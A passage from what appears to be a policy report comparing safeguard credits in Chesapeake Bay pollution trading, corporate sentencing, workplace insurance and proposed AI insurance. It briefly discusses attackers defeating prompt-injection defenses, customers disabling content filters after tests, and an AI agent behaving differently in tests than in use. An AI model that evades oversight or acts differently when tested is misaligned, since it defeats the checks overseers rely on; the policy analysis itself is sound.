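| Every estimate is twice the truth | 500 lb | 1,000 lb |
| Every estimate is three times the truth | 333 lb | 667 lb |

With a single farm, the 2:1 ratio prevents a shortfall that would otherwise happen half the time. With 100 farms, the errors mostly cancel out, so a ratio of about 1.1:1 would usually be enough.

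Buying credits from more farms doesn't cancel out a bias shared by every estimate. The 2:1 ratio can offset a bias of up to a factor of two, but a bias that large leaves no margin for random error. At a factor of three, the trade adds 333 pounds of pollution to the Bay. If a practice doesn't reduce pollution at all, no ratio is high enough. A regulator would need to know the size of the bias to choose the right ratio, and if it knew that, it could correct the estimates instead.

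The Chesapeake Bay Program (2012) listed other options, including cautious estimates and a reserve pool of credits to cover shortfalls. Much like insurance, a pool can make up for a few farms that fall short, but it runs out if all the estimates are too high.

The ratio also applies only to trades and offsets. The formula for a state's own progress has no such factor, so a state gets full credit for the estimated pounds.

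### The model and the rivers

The Bay has a network of monitoring stations with records going back to 1985. No AI regulator has anything comparable. Dennison and colleagues compared those records with the model. The nine rivers with stations near their mouths carry about two thirds of the nutrients that reach the Bay. After adjustment for wet and dry years, nitrogen had declined in the four largest rivers, but phosphorus had declined in only three of the nine.

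The model is more accurate for the Patuxent River than for the Choptank. In 1985, sewage plants and other measurable sources supplied about half of the nutrients in the Patuxent. They have since cut their discharges by more than 80%, and the model's figures closely match the station's measurements. In the Choptank, such sources supplied less than 1% of the nutrients, and nearly all the rest came from runoff. The model calculates that phosphorus there has fallen since 1985, but the station's measurements show it has risen steadily since the mid-1990s.

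A statistical analysis based on monitoring data found the same pattern across the watershed between 1992 and 2012. Both the analysis and the Program's model showed that total nitrogen had fallen. For phosphorus, the model showed reductions from most types of source, while the monitoring data implied an increase, driven largely by farm and urban runoff. STAC's *CESR Report in Brief* (2024) concluded that the model's predictions "have overestimated program effectiveness".

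The cleanup has still reduced pollution. The model estimates that yearly nitrogen fell from 370 million pounds in 1985 to 258 million in 2021, and that three quarters of the drop came from better sewage treatment and cleaner air. The problem is mainly with the reductions estimated from credited practices.

### Why the rivers lagged behind

Delay is the explanation most favorable to the model. Nitrogen in groundwater can take from less than a year to more than 50 years to reach a stream, so a river may still be carrying fertilizer from the 1980s. If delay explained the entire gap, the states could wait for it to close. One analysis attributed a considerable part of the nitrogen gap to delay, but less of the phosphorus gap. Delay also makes the credits hard to challenge, because a practice that doesn't work looks the same for years as one whose benefits haven't arrived yet.

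The percentages may be too high. Studies that find improvements in water quality mostly rely on models, while field measurements show mixed results or little improvement. Researchers probably also maintain their test plots better than farmers do. Some practices work by storing nutrients in soil or plants, and the store can fill up. Conservation tillage, in which farmers disturb the soil less, reliably reduces erosion and the phosphorus attached to soil particles. But it can increase dissolved phosphorus, which does more to feed algae.

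A credit can be wrong even when the panel's percentage for a practice is correct. Dennison and colleagues give the example of two neighboring farms in an area where the average runoff is 20 pounds of nitrogen per acre. One farmer is careful and loses 10 pounds per acre, while the other loses 30. A practice that removes 50% earns 10 pounds of credit per acre on either farm, because the credit is based on the area's average. But it saves only 5 pounds per acre on the careful farm and would save 15 on the other. The programs are voluntary, and the careful farmer may well be the one who signs up, in which case the state claims twice the real reduction.

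Poor targeting makes this worse. Many studies suggest that 5% to 20% of the land produces 50% to 90% of the runoff and pollution. But a practice earns the same credit on any land of the same type in the same area, so advisers have little reason to spend months persuading a reluctant farmer with a badly polluting field when a neighbor is willing.

Pollution was also growing at the source. *Watershed Components of the CESR Report* (Stephenson 2023) describes Smith Creek, one of the Program's showcase watersheds. Over three decades the number of practices there quadrupled, but livestock numbers and nitrogen in the water also rose. Nitrogen might have risen further without the practices. But the Program had also undercounted animals and fertilizer sales, so its estimate of the pollution before any practices was too low.

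Dennison and colleagues do not say how much each cause contributed, and the monitoring stations are too far apart to determine it. But they think the accounting system was one cause, because managers who have to count practices pay less attention to whether the practices work. Measuring the result on a farm costs money and earns no extra credit.

### Paying for results

Their main proposal is to reward farmers for reducing pollution rather than for installing practices. If each of the two farms in the example had 100 acres and a program paid $10 for every pound of nitrogen kept out of the water, the careful farmer would earn $5,000 and the neighbor $15,000. A payment per acre would give both farmers the same amount. Paying by the pound could also make it worthwhile to adopt practices such as manure treatment, which cost a lot up front and do little for the farm itself. Existing programs usually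 cover only part of that cost.

It is hard to decide what to measure. Payments based on the existing model would reflect its errors. Dennison and colleagues suggest using finer-scale models, phosphorus levels in the soil, or the quality of nearby streams, and some pilot programs have paid groups of landowners when local water quality improved. But weather and other farms also affect a stream, and as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows, pay based on a noisy measure is expensive when people dislike risk. Farmers would also have a reason to appear to pollute as much as possible before the program began.

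The proposal therefore includes small trials, or "sandboxes", in which an agency tests a new rule without disrupting existing programs. The agency would commit in advance to pursue wider reform if the trial succeeded.

The 2025 deadline then passed with the nitrogen and phosphorus goals unmet, according to *Governor Moore Announces Maryland Achieves Nearly All 2025 Chesapeake Bay Restoration Goals*, from the Maryland Governor's Office. The region met its sediment goal, but the Program's rules use model estimates to determine whether a goal has been met. Dennison and colleagues had reported that sediment in most of the monitored rivers had increased since 1985, though some had improved recently.

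In December 2025 the partners adopted a revised agreement. They will keep working toward the old targets until 2030 and then adopt new ones to meet by 2040. According to a letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Van Hollen's office, the draft called for basing the new targets and plans on an updated model. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Chesapeake Bay Leaders Agree on Longer Timeline and Tribal Role in Cleanup* says the agreement still "bets on voluntary measures".

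Maryland has moved closer to the committee's advice on targeting. *Governor Moore and Chesapeake Bay Program Executive Council Approve Revised Agreement*, from the Maryland Governor's Office, describes five waterways where the state will test concentrating projects in one area. The partnership as a whole does not appear to have switched to paying for measured results.

### The case for crediting practices

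Defenders of the system can argue that few farmers would have adopted these practices without it. Regulators could not order most of them to act, and nobody had an affordable way to measure runoff from tens of thousands of properties. Waiting for proof might have taken decades. With a fixed credit, a state knows in advance what its money will buy, and farmers know they will qualify if they do the work.

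Some evidence supports this view. Studies that closely monitored single fields and small streams show that conservation practices can reduce pollution. Dennison and colleagues also conclude that these practices and more efficient farming helped prevent large increases in pollution as livestock numbers grew.

Adoption has been less impressive. Farmers have mostly chosen practices that benefit them, such as conservation tillage, which lowers operating costs. A federal survey from 2003 to 2006 found it on 88% of the watershed's cropland, and many of those farmers would probably have adopted it without credit. Practices that mainly help people downstream, such as stream buffers, remain much less popular. Even in the model's estimates, less runoff accounted for only 9% of the reduction in nitrogen between 2009 and 2021. Crediting probably led farmers to adopt more practices, but there is little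 sign that they adopted enough of those that mainly help people downstream.

### An agreed table for AI safeguards

An AI regulator could copy this system by having a panel assign a percentage to each type of safeguard, such as 50% for classifiers that screen requests. Developers would know what credit to expect, and the regulator would not have to test every product. Three of the Bay's rules would also be worth copying: counting studies that found no benefit, giving the lowest value when details are missing, and ending the credit unless someone checks the safeguard again.

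But the panel would have weaker evidence than its Chesapeake Bay counterparts, who could at least consult field studies. The expert judgments of AI mitigations that Saeri and colleagues collected are not based on observed catastrophes.

The problem of the two farms would also arise if the regulator applied the percentages to an industry average. Suppose the average unmitigated risk is $1 billion a year and the classifier removes 50% of each developer's risk. Every developer that installs one gets $500 million off its charge. A developer whose model creates $200 million of risk would remove $100 million but be credited with $500 million. One whose model creates $1.8 billion would remove $900 million and get the same credit. The regulator therefore has to apply the percentage to each developer's own unmitigated risk, which means it still has to test each model.

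A cautious regulator might halve every credit, as a 2:1 ratio does. If the table gave a set of safeguards a 90% credit, the developer would receive 45% and pay $550 million on a $1 billion risk. That would still be too little if attackers had found a technique that cut the safeguards' true effectiveness to 20%, because the charge should then be $800 million. Every developer relying on the same kind of safeguard would be undercharged at once, so the error would not average out across the industry.

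The Bay's scientists found their shared error because their river stations took measurements that did not depend on the credit table. For AI, the closest substitute is probably to have outside red teams regularly attack complete, working systems, with no involvement from the panel that wrote the table. If safeguards rated at 90% repeatedly stopped only half of what they should, the regulator could cut the credit for all of them. It should commit to that rule before testing begins, because once a shortfall appeared, every developer with a discount would have a reason to defend the table.

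## Corporate fines and workplace insurance: credit for compliance programs

A compliance program is harder to inspect than a roof strap or a strip of grass beside a stream, because it consists mostly of documents, training sessions and people whose job is to raise objections. Most of the AI mitigations that Saeri and colleagues collected are also organizational, so a regulator would have to decide how much credit to give them.

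Two American programs have given credit for safeguards. Since 1991, federal courts have been able to reduce a convicted company's fine if it had an effective compliance program, but only 11 organizations received the reduction in the first thirty years. Since 1994, Pennsylvania has given employers with a certified safety committee a 5% discount on workers' compensation insurance. Thousands of employers have taken the discount, but researchers could not detect any overall effect on injuries.

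### The culpability score

The U.S. Sentencing Commission writes the guidelines that federal judges consult when they sentence a company. Under its *Guidelines Manual* (2024), the judge first sets a base fine that reflects how serious the crime was, usually the largest of the company's gain, the victims' loss and an amount from a table. The judge then works out a culpability score, which determines how far the fine rises above or falls below that base.

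The score starts at 5. The judge adds up to 5 points if managers took part in the crime or tolerated it, 3 for obstructing justice, and 1 or 2 for similar past offenses or for violating a court order. A company that reports its own crime, cooperates and accepts responsibility gets 5 points off. One that only cooperates and accepts responsibility gets 2 off. An effective compliance program takes off 3.

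Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier. The table applies some of them to a base fine of $10 million.

| Culpability score | Multiplier | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 to 3.2 | $16–32 million |
| 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $10–20 million |
| 3 | 0.6 to 1.2 | $6–12 million |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4–8 million |
| 0 or less | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5–2 million |

A program that lowers the score from 5 to 2 therefore cuts the fine by 60%. The same three-point reduction cuts the fine by only about 38% for a company that starts at 8 because its managers were involved, but by at least 83% for one that has already reached 3 by cooperating.

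A company loses the credit if it learns of the crime and then unreasonably delays telling the authorities, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2013). The credit is also hard to get when senior managers took part in the crime. Since 2010, such a company can still qualify, but only if its compliance staff report directly to the board and the program discovered the crime before outsiders did.

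### Eleven out of 4,946

*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) reviews the Commission's data. Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations from fiscal year 1992 through 2021, and 11 of them received the credit for an effective compliance program.

The simplest explanation is that few of these organizations had a compliance program. Among those with information available, 89.6% had none and only 398 had one. Seven in ten had fewer than 50 employees. The median fine was $100,000, so a 60% reduction would have saved a typical offender perhaps $60,000, less than the yearly cost of a compliance officer.

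Many of the organizations could not have received the credit. Judges applied the fine rules to only 2,421 of them, because the rules exclude most environmental, food and drug, and import and export crimes, and judges can skip the rules when a company cannot pay. Judges added points for 58.3% of those 2,421 organizations because managers had joined in the crime or tolerated it.

The 11 are not obvious models to copy. Seven also had points added because managers had been involved in the crime or tolerated it, and none of the 11 had reported its crime to the authorities. Grilli and colleagues could not explain how the programs had met the Commission's standard, because the court documents did not describe them in enough detail.

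A company whose program prevents crime never reaches sentencing, and prosecutors may decide not to charge one whose program caught a crime early. Courts therefore see the programs that failed, and the count of 11 doesn't show how many companies in America had one that worked. A judge who has just heard how employees rigged bids for years may also find it hard to call the company's program effective.

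The same selection makes it hard to learn anything from the 89.6%. Grilli and colleagues suggest that lacking an effective program may contribute to prosecution. That could be true, but most small businesses probably have no formal program, including those that never break the law. Testing the idea would require comparing convicted companies with similar companies that were never charged. Fiscal year 2021 was the only year in which more than half of the sentenced organizations (58%) had a program. Perhaps programs had spread without preventing crime, or prosecutors had turned to larger companies.

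The credit was also a weak incentive by itself. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of a conviction with a $10 million base fine. A credit that lowers the middle of the fine range from $15 million to $6 million is worth $90,000 a year if the company is certain to get it. If only 3% of programs qualify, roughly 11 out of 398, the credit is worth less than $3,000 a year. Some of the 398 fell outside the fine rules, so the real odds were better than that, but hardly high enough for the credit to cover the cost of a compliance department.

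### What prosecutors ask

A compliance program probably helps a company more before sentencing than at sentencing. Since 1999, the Justice Department has told prosecutors to consider a company's program when they decide whether to charge it. If the program is good, they may defer the prosecution or settle.

The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) sets out three questions for prosecutors: whether the program is well designed, whether it has the resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice.

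Prosecutors assess a program's design by looking at whether the company has identified its main risks and built its policies, training and reporting channels around them. To assess resources and authority, they look at whether compliance staff are independent and can get the data they need. They also compare what the company spends on technology to find business opportunities with what it spends to detect risks. An AI regulator could similarly compare the computing power a developer gives its safety staff with the amount it uses to train new models. *ECI-CW TPRM 2026* (Appel, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the head of the department's Criminal Division urged boards and executives to approve ample resources for compliance.

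Whether a program works in practice is the hardest question to answer. The department does not treat a crime as proof that the program failed. If the program found the crime in time for the company to fix the problem and report it, the department counts that strongly in the program's favor. Prosecutors also want to see that the company tests its controls, investigates complaints properly and works out the root cause of misconduct. They can then check whether the company changed anything as a result. Paul Weiss' *DOJ releases first ever department wide corporate enforcement policy* confirms that the department still expected root-cause analysis under the policy it adopted in 2026.

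This evidence is better than a policy manual because it shows what happened, such as a complaint made on a certain date, the investigation that followed, and whether a manager lost a bonus. But the answers do not produce a score. Two prosecutors could disagree about the same record, and a company cannot know in advance how much a given improvement will help.

The department has extended these questions to AI. The 2024 revision added an assessment of how companies manage the risks of the AI they use, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*. On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) issued separate guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI, which it calls "super intelligence". A co-chair of its task force on the subject encouraged companies to limit what AI agents are authorized to do, monitor their effects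 in real time and welcome independent testing.

Those are sensible things to look for, and independent testing in particular would give prosecutors evidence that doesn't come from the developer. But *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department does not intend to become a "general regulator" of AI. Its guidance covers compliance with existing law, and a developer might create a great deal of catastrophic risk without breaking the law.

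The value of leniency also depends on the threat of a penalty. If the chance of a penalty halves, so does the value of any credit against it. *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases* (Jaeger, 2026) reports a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen that includes criminal investigations, lawsuits and settlements already reached. A yearly charge on AI developers would not have this weakness, as long as the regulator collected it.

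### Cosmetic compliance

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec made the best-known case against such credits in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). She argues that courts and regulators can easily see whether a company has a code of conduct, a training course and a hotline, but can't easily tell whether these change anyone's behavior. If the law rewards a company just for having them, the company can adopt them at little cost, collect the credit and continue a profitable practice. The credit then weakens deterrence, because the company faces a smaller penalty for the same conduct, and the paperwork is an added expense.

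Krawiec adds that lawyers, consultants and compliance staff have a stake in how "effective" is defined. The law leaves the term vague, and those who define it in practice are often the people who sell or run the programs. Even when acting in good faith, they may prefer a definition that calls for more of their work.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but did not explain how to comply. Employers created equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures to show that they took the law seriously. Others copied them, and the structures became the normal sign of a law-abiding company.

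*When Organizations Rule* (2011), a later study by Edelman and colleagues, analyzed decades of federal discrimination rulings and found that judges had increasingly come to share this view, treating the existence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. In effect, employers had helped write the standard that courts used to judge them.

A regulator could reduce the problem Krawiec describes by checking more carefully. The problem Edelman describes is more difficult, because the checker may sincerely believe that having a grievance procedure is the same as complying. The AI industry may already have taken the early steps toward this second problem. Several leading developers voluntarily published safety frameworks before California required large developers to have one. The law may simply have adopted a good idea, but the companies' own documents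 still shaped what a regulator now expects to see.

### Did the programs reduce violations?

Defenders of the sentencing credit point to how many companies responded to it. An advisory group told the Commission in 2003 that the guidelines had succeeded in encouraging companies to develop compliance programs. Other agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the health department's inspector general, based their own policies on the same criteria. Grilli and colleagues quote a claim that the guidelines helped create the profession of ethics and compliance officer.

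Since companies almost never received the credit, they were presumably responding to the prospect of leniency from prosecutors or to what their competitors were doing. Either way, this is evidence that the guidelines led companies to create compliance programs, but not that the programs reduced crime.

There is little direct evidence on whether compliance programs reduce violations. McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers tested the guidelines' assumptions in *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (2002) and found no sign that ethics programs at large American companies reduced violations of workplace safety law. Cause and effect are hard to separate in studies like this, because a company that has been in trouble has more reason to start a program.

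Since 1991, California has required employers to have a written program for preventing injuries, and inspectors check for it. RAND, a research organization, evaluated the requirement (Medical Xpress, 2012) and found that when inspectors looked beyond the document and cited an employer for failing to train workers, fix hazards or investigate injuries, the employer's injury rate fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Most citations were for lacking the written program, and these had no such effect.

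RAND found no evidence that the state's workplace death rate had fallen after the rule took effect. The share of first inspections that found violations of the rule was about the same in 2007 as in 1993, so uninspected employers seem not to have learned from inspected ones. The practices were worth having, but the legal duty to write them down did not get many employers to adopt them.

Edelman also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which a company hires a compliance officer for show but the officer takes the job seriously, makes allies and wins some arguments. That probably happens at some AI developers too, but a regulator can't assume that it has happened at a particular one.

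### A 5% discount for a safety committee

Pennsylvania's discount rewards a much more specific measure, a certified workplace safety committee. According to the Pennsylvania Department of Labor and Industry's *State-Certified Workplace Safety Committee Program*, the committee needs at least two representatives of the employer and two of the employees. It must meet every month, and its members must take yearly training, which the state offers as a one-hour session. The employer keeps agendas, attendance lists and minutes for five years. To renew the certificate, the employer attests in an application that the committee still meets the requirements.

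The discount is worth far more to large employers. The average eligible policy costs $11,100 a year, so the discount would be $555. If the monthly meetings last an hour, four members would spend 52 hours a year on meetings and training, and the discount would be worth about $11 for each hour. An employer with a $94,500 policy, the average among participants, would save $4,725 for the same 52 hours.

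Liu, Burns and colleagues evaluated the discount in a 2010 RAND study, *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*. Employers with more injuries were more likely to join the program, so simply comparing injury rates would have been misleading. The researchers instead estimated each employer's probability of joining from characteristics such as its size, industry and past injuries. They then compared changes in injury rates between participants and non-participants that had been about equally likely to join.

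Injury rates fell no more at participating employers than at others. But the state had audited some of the committees, so the researchers could separate employers that followed the rules from those that only had the certificate. Injuries fell at employers that had trained their committee members as required. So many employers failed to meet this and other requirements that the program as a whole had no detectable effect.

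In an earlier version of the study, Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008) concluded that a properly run committee probably prevents injuries but that too few employers ran one. This is plausible, because if a quarter of the certified employers complied and cut their injuries by 10% (both invented figures), injuries across all participants would fall by only 2.5%, which a study could easily miss. However, employers that train their committees may also be more careful in other ways, so the committees may not account for all of the drop.

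The insurance data support the same conclusion. The Pennsylvania Compensation Rating Bureau's *Certified Safety Committee Program 2025 Analysis of Experience* (2026) covers 2006 to 2022. For every $100 of premium before the discount, participants paid $95. They would have had to pay $102 for their losses to be the same share of their premiums as other employers' losses were. By 2022 that figure was $104.

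The $100 premium is already adjusted for each employer's past claims, so it partly accounts for how dangerous the workplace is. Participants did slightly worse than that adjusted premium predicted, while the discount assumes they will do 5% better. This does not mean that committees cause accidents. The Pennsylvania Compensation Rating Bureau cautions that insurers make other adjustments before setting the final price, so participants did not necessarily pay too little.

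The 5% discount can also credit an employer twice for the same improvement. If a safety committee prevents injuries, the employer has fewer claims, and the adjustment for past claims lowers its premium within a few years even without the discount. The Basel Committee forbade this kind of double counting when banks adjusted their capital for internal controls.

The state reports that employers have set up more than 13,450 committees and saved over $943 million in premiums. These figures count only certificates and discounts, so they couldn't have shown that the program wasn't working, but the audits could have. If the state had required employers to pass an audit to get the discount, the money would have gone mainly to those whose injuries were falling.

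### Safety frameworks, boards and risk officers

An AI developer's organizational safeguards might include a published safety framework, a board committee that oversees risk and an officer with the power to delay a release. A flat discount for these would be even easier to exploit than Pennsylvania's. A 5% discount on an annual charge of $1 billion would save a developer $50 million, and it could set up a committee that meets monthly and changes nothing for a tiny fraction of that.

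Crediting these measures separately would also count them twice, as crediting training would at a chemical plant. When a risk officer gets a filter fixed, the improvement already shows up in test results. The main argument for a separate credit is that a good officer also finds dangers that no test covers, but a regulator cannot tell how much that is worth.

It would be safer to make these measures, like an approved safety case, a condition of receiving any credit. A developer whose risk officer lacked enough authority or staff would pay the full charge, however good its test results. This would give developers a strong reason to have a working risk office, and the regulator would not have to decide whether the office removes 5% or 15% of the risk.

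The regulator would still have to tell a working office from a cosmetic one. The Justice Department's third question suggests what to look for:

| Measure | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A published document | Decisions that followed it when this was expensive |
| Board committee | Minutes and attendance lists | Plans that managers changed after its objections |
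| Risk officer | A title and a budget | Releases the officer delayed, and how often executives overruled the officer |

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence of the better kind. But one delay doesn't prove much, and a developer that knew the regulator was counting delays could delay a release it wasn't ready to make anyway. The regulator should also read the cases in which someone objected and was overruled. Records of those cases are harder to stage, and a developer that claims to have none either has staff who almost never disagree with it or isn't recording their objections.

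A regulator could test some of this directly. With the board's consent, it could plant a serious but invented warning in an internal test report and check whether the warning reached the risk officer. If twenty such warnings all got through, the regulator could be 95% confident that the developer loses no more than about 14% of them. Staff might learn to recognize the planted warnings, and the exercise doesn't test what the officer would do next. But unlike an attendance list or a signed attestation, it measures how the organization behaves.

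American judges assess a compliance program after it has failed, and they have almost never called one effective. An AI regulator would assess programs before any catastrophe, when most of them would look fine, so it is more likely to repeat Pennsylvania's mistake than the courts'. The regulator could gain some of the judges' hindsight from smaller incidents by checking, after each one, whether the developer's own staff found it, how long they took to report it and whether they fixed the cause.

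Under the sentencing rules, a company that discovers a crime can keep its credit if it reports the crime promptly, but loses it if it delays. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to incidents, but the record suggests that this alone would not be enough. Only 1.5% of organizations sentenced under the fine rules had earned the five points for reporting themselves, although those points can cut a fine by 90% or more. Some companies that reported themselves probably avoided prosecution and so never appeared in the data. Others may not have reported because they expected nobody to find out, so the regulator would still have to require searches of developers' transcripts.

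## Discounts proposed for AI developers: insurance, bonds and tax credits

Researchers, insurers and campaigners have proposed several ways for safer AI developers to pay less. An insurer could lower their premiums, investors could accept a lower return on a bond that covers a disaster, and a government could cut their taxes. The schemes differ in what they reward and who judges it.

| Scheme | What the developer is judged on | Who judges |
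|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Test results and measures in place | The insurer, often through outside auditors |
| Catastrophe bond | A score for safety practices | An index, and the investors who rely on it |
| Mutual insurer | Shared safety standards | Other developers |
| Tax credit | Money spent on security research | The tax authority |

### An insurance premium built from tests

The most detailed proposal comes from Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. It mainly concerns companies that build or use AI agents. Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so any record of claims would soon be out of date. Trout and colleagues would therefore base the premium largely on tests:

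premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a failure, which an insurer can estimate from similar accidents and from red teaming, in which testers look for the worst a system can be made to do. Probability is how often the system fails in realistic trials, and exposure is how much the customer uses it. The last three terms in the numerator are multipliers for the system's design and safeguards, the industry where it is used, and the chance that one cause will produce claims from many customers at once.

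Suppose an agent handles 1 million tasks a year and causes a loss once in 100,000 tasks, at an average cost of $20,000. The expected loss is $200,000. With multipliers of 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for a risky industry and 1.25 for accumulation, and a profit margin of 10%, the premium is about $333,000. Without the discount for safeguards it would be $417,000. (All these figures are invented.)

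Trout and colleagues want insurers to give such discounts even when they cannot say exactly how much a safeguard reduces losses. Property insurers in fire-prone areas already adjust premiums for the slope of the land, the usual winds and the brush near a house. Their AI example is defenses against prompt injection. One technique, CaMeL, separates the instructions an agent follows from the data it reads, which gives firm guarantees against some attacks. Other defenses look for suspicious text, and a creative attacker can get past them. An insurer can see that CaMeL deserves a bigger discount without knowing how much bigger. If it charged the same for both kinds of defense, customers would have less reason to choose the better one.

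This is a good argument for ranking safeguards, but an insurer setting a premium also has to estimate how much each one reduces risk. Fire insurers can check their multipliers against records of houses that burned, but an AI insurer would mostly be guessing.

The formula can also lead to the double counting that the Basel Committee forbade. If a filter halves the failure rate in tests and the insurer then applies a multiplier of 0.8 for the same filter, the total credit is 60% instead of 50%. The multiplier should cover only what the tests don't measure, such as how quickly staff can shut the agent down.

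### Repeated tests and deeper access

Trout and colleagues propose repeating the technical tests about every quarter and the full audit every year, because a discount based on one test would soon be out of date. Insured companies would have time to fix problems between two rounds of an audit, and those that failed to fix them would pay a higher premium or lose their coverage.

Later, much of the checking could become automatic. The company that supplies the underlying model could tell the insurer whether a customer has switched off the content filter and how often the filter blocks something. This would catch customers who switch the filter off after a test. It would help less when the customer is the model developer, because the developer would be reporting on its own filter.

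Trout and colleagues also want "meaningfully lower premiums" for customers that give testers deeper access, though they acknowledge that access has costs for security and staff time. If that access reveals bad safeguards, however, the insurer should raise the developer's premium rather than lower it.

An insurer may not need a separate discount for access. Suppose three developers have residual risks of $100 million, $300 million and $500 million a year, and the insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges each the average of $300 million. The safest developer then has a reason to allow a thorough test and pay $100 million. The average for the other two rises to $400 million, so the middle one allows a test as well, and the insurer can infer that the third is the riskiest. This works only if the developers know roughly how risky they are and no competing insurer offers the riskiest developer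 a cheap policy without a test.

Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents and runs the AIUC-1 certification program. The proposal cites AIUC-1 as an example of a standard with quarterly testing, so it recommends something close to AIUC's own product. This commercial interest is a reason to check the proposal's precedents, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The other contributors include people from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, who do not necessarily endorse every claim.

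### Where the 40% and the 25% come from

Trout and colleagues cite two precedents for large discounts. They write that nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers routinely cut premiums by up to 25% for customers with excellent security.

The source cited for the nuclear figure is Gudgel (2023), *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, a history of how the US government and private insurers have shared the risk of reactor accidents since the 1950s. Gudgel finds that premiums are related to measures of plant safety. But federal inspectors also supervise these plants, so the relationship doesn't show how much the premiums contributed to safety. The 40% is also a difference between whole plants, so an AI insurer can't use it to set the discount for one more safeguard.

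The cyber figure is weaker support than it looks, because the discounts rewarded mostly what customers said about their own security. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019), one of the figure's sources, reports that individual underwriters, who decide on coverage and price, set the discount case by case. Of the nine underwriters interviewed in Britain, eight used forms on which applicants described their own security, three used external audits, and one used on-site audits.

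Panda and colleagues also collected prices that insurers had filed in California. In one filing, an information company with $40 million in revenue would pay $3,630 a year, with discounts of up to 25%, or $908, for measures such as a firewall. Their other figures allow a rough comparison:

| | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Expected loss without a firewall (1.5% chance of losing $170,000) | $2,550 |
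| Reduction if the firewall prevents 80% of losses | $2,040 |
| Cost of the firewall | $2,960 |
| Largest discount | $908 |

A company whose losses were fully insured would not buy the firewall for the sake of the discount. Claiming to have one costs nothing. (Most companies have other reasons to own a firewall, and the calculation uses a median loss, which leaves out the rare enormous ones.)

The insurer can still investigate after a breach and refuse to pay if the customer lied. Panda and colleagues model this as a game and estimate that an audit costs between $5,000 and $100,000. If the loss is $170,000 and an audit costs $5,000, the insurer stops auditing only if it believes that more than 97% of its customers have the security required for the discount. If an audit costs $100,000, that threshold falls to 41%, and above it every customer claims the discount, whether or not it has earned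 it. The researchers knew of only one case in which an insurer had refused a cyber claim because the customer lied about its security, and inferred that most insurers never audited.

Checking after the event would work even less well for a catastrophe, so someone has to check the safeguards beforehand. The developer in the first worked example saves $400 million a year by claiming that its safeguards are 90% effective when the true figure is 50%. If the safeguards work by preventing catastrophes, its yearly chance of causing one is 0.05%, and a penalty applied only after a catastrophe would have to exceed $800 billion to make the lie unprofitable on average. Refusing to pay the insurance claim would be a much smaller penalty, and would fall partly on the victims.

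### Whether insurers make anyone safer

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that AI insurers would do this well. In their account, cyber insurers lacked reliable data on attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

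Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They could learn from a questionnaire that a company used encryption, but not whether its staff had set it up properly. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, and customers often got no reward for better security. The 25% figure is consistent with this because it is the most an underwriter could give, not what a typical customer received.

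Insurers also learned little from their own claims. The lawyers who oversee an investigation sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, because a victim could use the record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect something similar with AI, where insurers might demand "symbolic safeguards" that help a developer defend a lawsuit without making its systems safer. The two would prefer that governments require companies to report incidents, so that the data is collected.

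Trout and colleagues think cyber insurance has a better record than its reputation suggests, though they accept that most scholars are skeptical of it. The gap in loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) between the best and worst quartiles of large cyber insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during the ransomware surge. They take this as a sign that careful selection and advice reduced claims. They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies, compared with 250% across the economy.

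Neither comparison establishes whether insurance makes customers safer. Ranking insurers by their results always produces a gap, and some of it is luck. A careful insurer may also have picked safer customers without making any of them safer. The German companies that bought insurance may have been better run to begin with.

The disagreement is partly about which risks an insurer can test. An agent that gives customers wrong refunds fails often enough for trials to measure its failure rate, so the formula could work quite well for that risk. Schwarcz and Wolff's objections are much stronger for an engineered epidemic or an agent that behaves differently in tests than in use.

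*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm. Insurance normally makes customers less careful because someone else will pay for their accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. An insurer reduces harm overall only if its inspections, conditions and prices more than offset this effect.

Trout thinks this is possible for AI because developers already have weak reasons to be careful about catastrophes. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion in harm cannot pay for 90% of it, so even without insurance it can ignore most of the cost. Trout also cites the race for market share, how easily competitors can copy safety research, and overconfident founders.

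The potential benefit would not arise without intervention. Trout recommends a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialized insurer that they jointly own. The law would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the single company they cover. A single insurer would not risk losing customers to a more lenient one. But if its tests missed a risk, every developer's discount would contain the same error.

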